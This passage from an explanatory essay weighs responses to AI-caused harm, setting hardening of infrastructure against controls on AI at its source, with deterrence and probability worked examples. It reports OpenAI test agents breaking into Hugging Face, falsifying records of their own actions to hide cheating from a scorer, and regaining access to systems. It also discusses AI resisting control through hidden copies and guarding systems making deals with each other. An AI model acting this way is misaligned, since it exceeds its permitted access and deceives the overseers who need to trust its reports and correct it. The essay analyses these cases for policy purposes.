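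A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week. If it starts with the wrong response, it may also ruin its chances of switching to the right one.

The players also looked for no-regret responses they could begin immediately. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Responders could take these steps without identifying the culprit, though they would need to know which data centres to isolate. The players doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, because it would need to know where they were and get help from the companies that made or ran them.

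Before the players had settled on a suspect, not knowing the cause also meant they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, so they leaned towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. They wanted better ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

Attribution unsurprisingly dominated the discussion, since Smith and colleagues had asked the players to consider who was responsible. The exercise also can't show whether any of the responses would have worked. But the responses conflict regardless of how the players felt about it, since a real government would face the same choice over China.

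Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread as far as they had by the second turn. A correct diagnosis after a week might therefore have come too late, which is a good argument for preparing backups and secure communications beforehand.

### What each cause calls for

Once responders have contained the damage, they have to stop it from happening again, and for this the causes need different treatment.

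| Cause | What would remove it | What happens if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Arrest and prosecution | Police look for a person while a fault or an AI agent continues |
| Misuse by a state | Sanctions, or retaliation to make it stop | A state that did nothing may strike back |
| Misalignment | Recall of the model and all its copies, then retraining | A human attacker switches to another model |
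| Accident | A design fix | An intruder looks for another flaw |

Mistaking the cause is most dangerous when it leads to retaliation, which can start a second disaster. Other misdirected responses mostly waste time, though delay can do harm too. In 2024, CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty update quickly because it knew the update was its own. A long search for a hacker would have left more computers to repair.

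Recalling an AI model is harder than recalling a car, because a car can't copy itself and the manufacturer usually has a record of who bought it. OpenAI could recall its model because it controlled the computers that held the copies. Once a developer releases a model's weights to the public, or someone steals them, nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

One event may need several of these remedies. The Hugging Face break-in needed a recall, a design fix at both companies and a legal inquiry into how OpenAI ran its tests. Recalling the main model wouldn't have been enough even inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model, which had played no part in the break-in, found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to an internal system.

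### Deterrence needs somebody to deter

*Deterrence* means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than they would gain. If an attack is worth *G* to the attacker and the punishment would cost them *P*, they should hold back when

*a* × *P* > *G*

where *a* is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes them. With a gain of 10 and a punishment of 50, any chance above 20% is enough. So deterrence doesn't require victims to solve every case. Lin makes a similar point from the attacker's side: an attacker can never be certain of staying hidden, and that risk makes deterrence possible.

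The formula assumes an attacker who makes a decision, knows about the threat and has something to lose. Governments normally fit this description, as do most criminals. Terrorists who are willing to die are harder to deter. The formula does not apply to accidents, which nobody chooses, but the prospect of being sued can make a company more careful.

Misaligned AI fits the formula worst, because it may not value anything that people can threaten to take away. A threat can also teach an AI system to hide what it does instead of stopping. The agents that attacked Hugging Face responded to the possibility of failing their test by hiding their cheating. According to Forlini, they put a great deal of work into altering the records of their own actions so that the scorer wouldn't notice it.

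Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part after describing the activity as unethical. They held back without being threatened, which is a reason to take training seriously, but their refusal didn't stop the hundreds of other agents that joined in.

Governments can instead threaten the developer, which has money, staff and a reputation to lose. Alabama's subpoena may encourage other companies to supervise their tests more closely. But this deterrence works only on people who still control the model. Punishing the developer wouldn't stop an AI system that was running on rented or stolen computers.

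Deterrence also depends on not punishing the innocent. If a country expects to be bombed for attacks that terrorists or AI agents carry out, it gains less by refraining from attacks of its own. And if countries retaliate on weak evidence, anyone who wants two of them to fight has a reason to make an attack on one look like the work of the other.

### Repeated attempts

Hardening gets less effective over time if nobody removes the cause, because a protection that stops most attempts will eventually face one that succeeds. If each attempt has a pass-through probability of *h* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

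1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If *h* is 10%, each attempt has a 90% chance of failing. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

| Attempts before someone removes the cause | *h* = 10% | *h* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Ten times better protection lets the defender withstand about ten times as many attempts at the same overall risk, but an AI agent can make attempts far faster than a person can. Finding the cause early helps by limiting the number of attempts. If there is one attempt a week and *h* is 10%, removing the cause after three weeks instead of ten reduces the risk from 65% to 27%.

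Real attempts are seldom independent, because both sides can learn from a failure. Suppose *h* starts at 10%. If the defender studies each failed attempt and halves *h* before the next one, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 19%. If the attacker learns instead, and *h* rises by two percentage points after each failure, the chance is 88%.

Defenders can learn from a failed attempt without knowing who is attacking, but they need to find out, before the next attempt, how it got as far as it did. CERT Polska's investigation of a single heating plant took more than three months, while OpenAI's agents were back on the internet the day after their tests resumed.

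## Hardening endpoints compared with acting on AI at its source

Most governments can fund both hardening and work on the causes of AI harm, but they have to decide whether the next million goes to spare transformers and respirators or to controlling AI systems themselves. An argument against one source control may not apply to another. For example, access limits keep a capable model away from most people, while alignment training changes the model's goals.

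### A few months' delay

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan returned to their 2025 case for defending the systems that AI might damage. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action, including keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan call trying to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands *nonproliferation*, the word for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

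Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, yet enforcement has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known and, by their estimate, the best models are at most a few months ahead of those available to the public. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, a government would have to restrict models with public weights and license new releases. These controls would depend on a single chokepoint, and a discovery that made training much cheaper could bypass it.

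Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spread defences across society. When worms began to spread through the early internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, repaired flaws faster and paid people to report them. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that search for flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders have made good use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, since for a while 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline.

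Tests of AI models support the claim about months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the leading ones, down from six to ten in early 2025. The gap can still matter for difficult work. In a British and American assessment released by NIST in July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5.

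But the 2026 essay is about misuse, and its main argument doesn't apply to misalignment. A developer that trains its own model to behave well keeps that benefit when a rival catches up, although the rival's model may be dangerous. Closer supervision of OpenAI's tests might have kept its agents out of Hugging Face, but limits on public release would not have.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting advanced models may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

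### Against a much more capable opponent

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, replied to the 2025 essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than people. It agrees that monitoring and similar controls are useful while AI is roughly at the human level, and that they might work indefinitely if AI never got much further, but it objects to relying on them once AI passes that level.

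The AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which every computer user's opponent is either an ordinary criminal or Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. A good password will stop the criminal, but Mossad will get what it wants some other way. Governments that face hostile intelligence agencies use computer security but also try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the other side. The group regards alignment as the equivalent for AI. It adds that defensive AI may be misaligned too. In its worst scenario, American and Chinese systems meant to guard against each other make a deal instead.

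This reply contradicts three of the five premises. If it is right, protection that stops a criminal won't work as well against an AI that can outthink its designers, blocking one route would only send such an AI to another, and the threat may already be inside the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly accept those premises but reject an assumption behind access limits, that a restriction can last long enough to be worth its drawbacks.

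The reply depends heavily on a forecast of how capable AI will become, and on how much that capability can achieve. An AI might outwit every intelligence agency and still be unable to turn a purely mechanical valve over a network.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds on physical limits of this kind. He divides incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. A response plan is useless in the second group. He argues that resilience can make control possible to regain in some of those cases, though still very costly, because defenders can rely on physical and mathematical constraints that even a superintelligent system can't get around, instead of having to outsmart it. For instance, robots could stop working unless their hardware regularly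 received a coded permission from equipment that people control. Large power stations could keep a physical shutdown that no digital command can override, and require two people to be present for a restart.

Hardening can also prepare people for a deliberate shutdown of the power grid. Most protections for a grid are meant to keep the electricity on, but people might have to turn it off to contain an AI that had spread widely, because data centres and factories need power. Gruetzemacher expects that this could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so leaders might not dare to order it. Food reserves, stocks of medicine and backup power would make a shutdown less harmful and therefore easier to order. They would also help in an ordinary blackout.

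These ideas give hardening its best chance of working in the worst scenarios, but they are at an early stage. Gruetzemacher assumes that systems secure today would also withstand a superintelligence. Physical limits don't stop an AI from persuading people to help it. Gruetzemacher also doesn't know which organisation could work out the full list of measures.

He also disagrees that people can respond without diagnosing the cause. If AI agents accidentally drain a market or a power supply by competing too fast for anyone to intervene, he recommends an automatic cut-off that resets quickly. But if an AI is resisting control, he says the restrictions have to stay until somebody confirms the threat is gone, because the system may have hidden copies of itself on consumer devices and could start again when the network returns.

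### What two source controls achieved

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before releasing its weights in November 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The released model still did better than its predecessor.

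The drop may matter more than it seems, because the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Suppose an attack needs ten successful steps in a row, each as hard as a typical test task, and failures are independent. With one try at each step, the attack works 37% of the time at the higher score and 12% at the lower. With two tries at each step, the figures are 91% and 69%. An AI agent can usually try again easily, so the filtering probably slows attackers down more than it stops them. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model on hacking material.

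In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. This programme, Project Glasswing, restricts access to AI at its source to give organisations time to harden their systems.

Finding flaws has turned out to be the easy part of making software secure. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in about the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

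Repairs were much slower for *open-source* software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, since the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it is made public had not yet passed.

Few repairs were on record even by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's open-source scanning, of which 217 were marked as fixed, 15 of them since early September. This comparison is a little unfair to the maintainers, who had not received most of the findings. According to the breakdown in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026),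 they had received about 5,080 of the publicly listed findings, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. They had fixed about 4% of those. Anthropic's list probably also misses some repairs, since VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic.

Some reports only added to the maintainers' work. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 by early November. He found 19 weren't security flaws and the other six were minor. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would let outsiders check.

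VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws. Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger, or the restriction may have worked; the count is consistent with both. The project does show that the value of a delay depends on who has to use it. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards, on 9 June, about nine weeks after Glasswing began. Nine weeks was useful to Mozilla, which has paid engineers, but much too short for a volunteer with a long queue of unread reports.

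### Protections that go out of date

Software that was safe enough last year can become unsafe when a new model finds a flaw in it, even if nobody has changed the code. Cryptography becomes less secure in the same way, and several protections described earlier depend on it, including signed orders to drones and signatures on bank backups.

In early December 2026, American officials urged a faster move to newer encryption because of unpublished discoveries about current cryptography, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat. On 30 November, Anthropic had published an attack, found by one of its models, on mathematical problems related to some of the newer methods. NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

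Suppose a new discovery defeats some protection every five years, and operators take two years to replace it. The endpoint is then exposed 40% of the time. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, this rises to 80%. Cutting the replacement time to six months would then lower it to 20%, so a protection that is easy to replace may be a better choice than a stronger one that is hard to replace.

Gruetzemacher's robots would have this problem, because an AI that broke the cryptography could forge their permissions. A purely mechanical shutdown at a power station would avoid it, though somebody would still have to maintain the mechanism.

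### Who pays for hardening

Open-source maintainers often work unpaid to protect everyone who uses their software. Utilities also pay for protection that mainly benefits others. Suppose a project costs a utility $20 million and prevents $50 million of expected damage, but only $5 million of that damage would fall on the utility, in repairs and lost sales. Society as a whole gains a net $30 million, but the utility loses $15 million.

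An investor-owned American utility usually has to persuade a state regulator that spending on hardening is reasonable before it can raise its prices to cover it. Until the regulator next reviews those prices, the money may come out of the utility's profits. Local customers may object to higher bills for protection that partly benefits people in the next state. Regulators also generally let a utility earn a profit on equipment it buys but not on staff costs, so a spare transformer is easier to fund than an annual drill in manual operation.

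Hardening also needs many organisations to act. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is one reason the United States has neglected it. Legislators must fund it, agencies must work together, and thousands of operators must make changes, whereas a president can act almost alone to restrict a few AI companies.

*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS by visiting fellow Andrew Faulhaber, describes the same difficulty from the responders' side. Private companies own most American critical infrastructure and mostly don't have to cooperate with the government. CISA coordinates the national response to a major cyberattack but has no clear power to direct other agencies, and some programmes for sharing threat information have lost funding and now charge for membership. Faulhaber wants an operations centre where officials can meet in person,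 since an attack might disrupt their communications. The article declares no funder or commercial interest.

Gruetzemacher considers resilience more politically achievable than slowing AI development. He may be right that resilience has fewer opponents, but that doesn't mean anyone will pay for it. He notes that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments both act on AI at its source and harden endpoints. The largest AI developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, hire independent evaluators and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic also wants a way to block or deter dangerous releases, though it leaves the method open. Public money would pay for engineers to help water utilities and rural electricity cooperatives, and for a national reserve of relays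 and industrial controllers. The system that processes reports of software flaws would expand to handle 10 to 100 times as many, each in under a week.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this plan because it sells AI that finds and repairs software flaws, and its own models add to the need for such repairs. The developer rules would burden Anthropic as well as its competitors. In the framework, Anthropic calls plans for resilience to loss of control less mature than those for biological and cyber threats.

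### Where the next dollar should go

The choice between hardening and alignment research can depend heavily on how capable AI becomes. As a made-up example, suppose the same money could fund either one. If AI remains weak enough for human defences to cope, hardening would prevent 80% of the damage and the research 20%. If AI becomes far more capable, hardening would prevent 10% and the research 40%.

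If the damage would be the same whether or not AI becomes far more capable, hardening is the better use of money unless the chance of far more capable AI is above two in three. If the damage would be ten times greater with far more capable AI, the research is better once that chance is above one in six. So Kapoor and Narayanan could be right that AI will probably remain manageable, and the AI Futures Project could still be right about where to spend the money. But this also depends on the research succeeding. If it prevented only 10% of the damage from far more capable AI, the same share as hardening, then hardening would be the better use of money unless such AI was certain.

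The strong conclusion requires hardening to *replace* work on causes. A government could justify that only if it were nearly certain that its defences would keep up with AI, and neither side's evidence comes close to supporting such certainty.

The case for access limits depends more on how quickly defenders can finish hardening. Suppose a dangerous ability will become public in six months and the hardening against it will take eight. A two-month delay eliminates the exposure. If the hardening will take two years, the same delay only shortens the exposure from 18 months to 16. If nobody is doing any hardening, the delay only postpones the damage. Access limits are most valuable when defenders are nearly ready. For Glasswing, additional funding should probably go to the people repairing open-source software, because extra time and reports are of little use to them without more help.

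Hardening is better value when the protection also helps with storms, equipment faults or seasonal disease. Control at the source is better value when one developer can cheaply prevent harm to many endpoints. If OpenAI had stopped the hacking test when its monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June 2026, it would have lost some research time. That loss would probably have been much less expensive than the repairs and investigations that followed.
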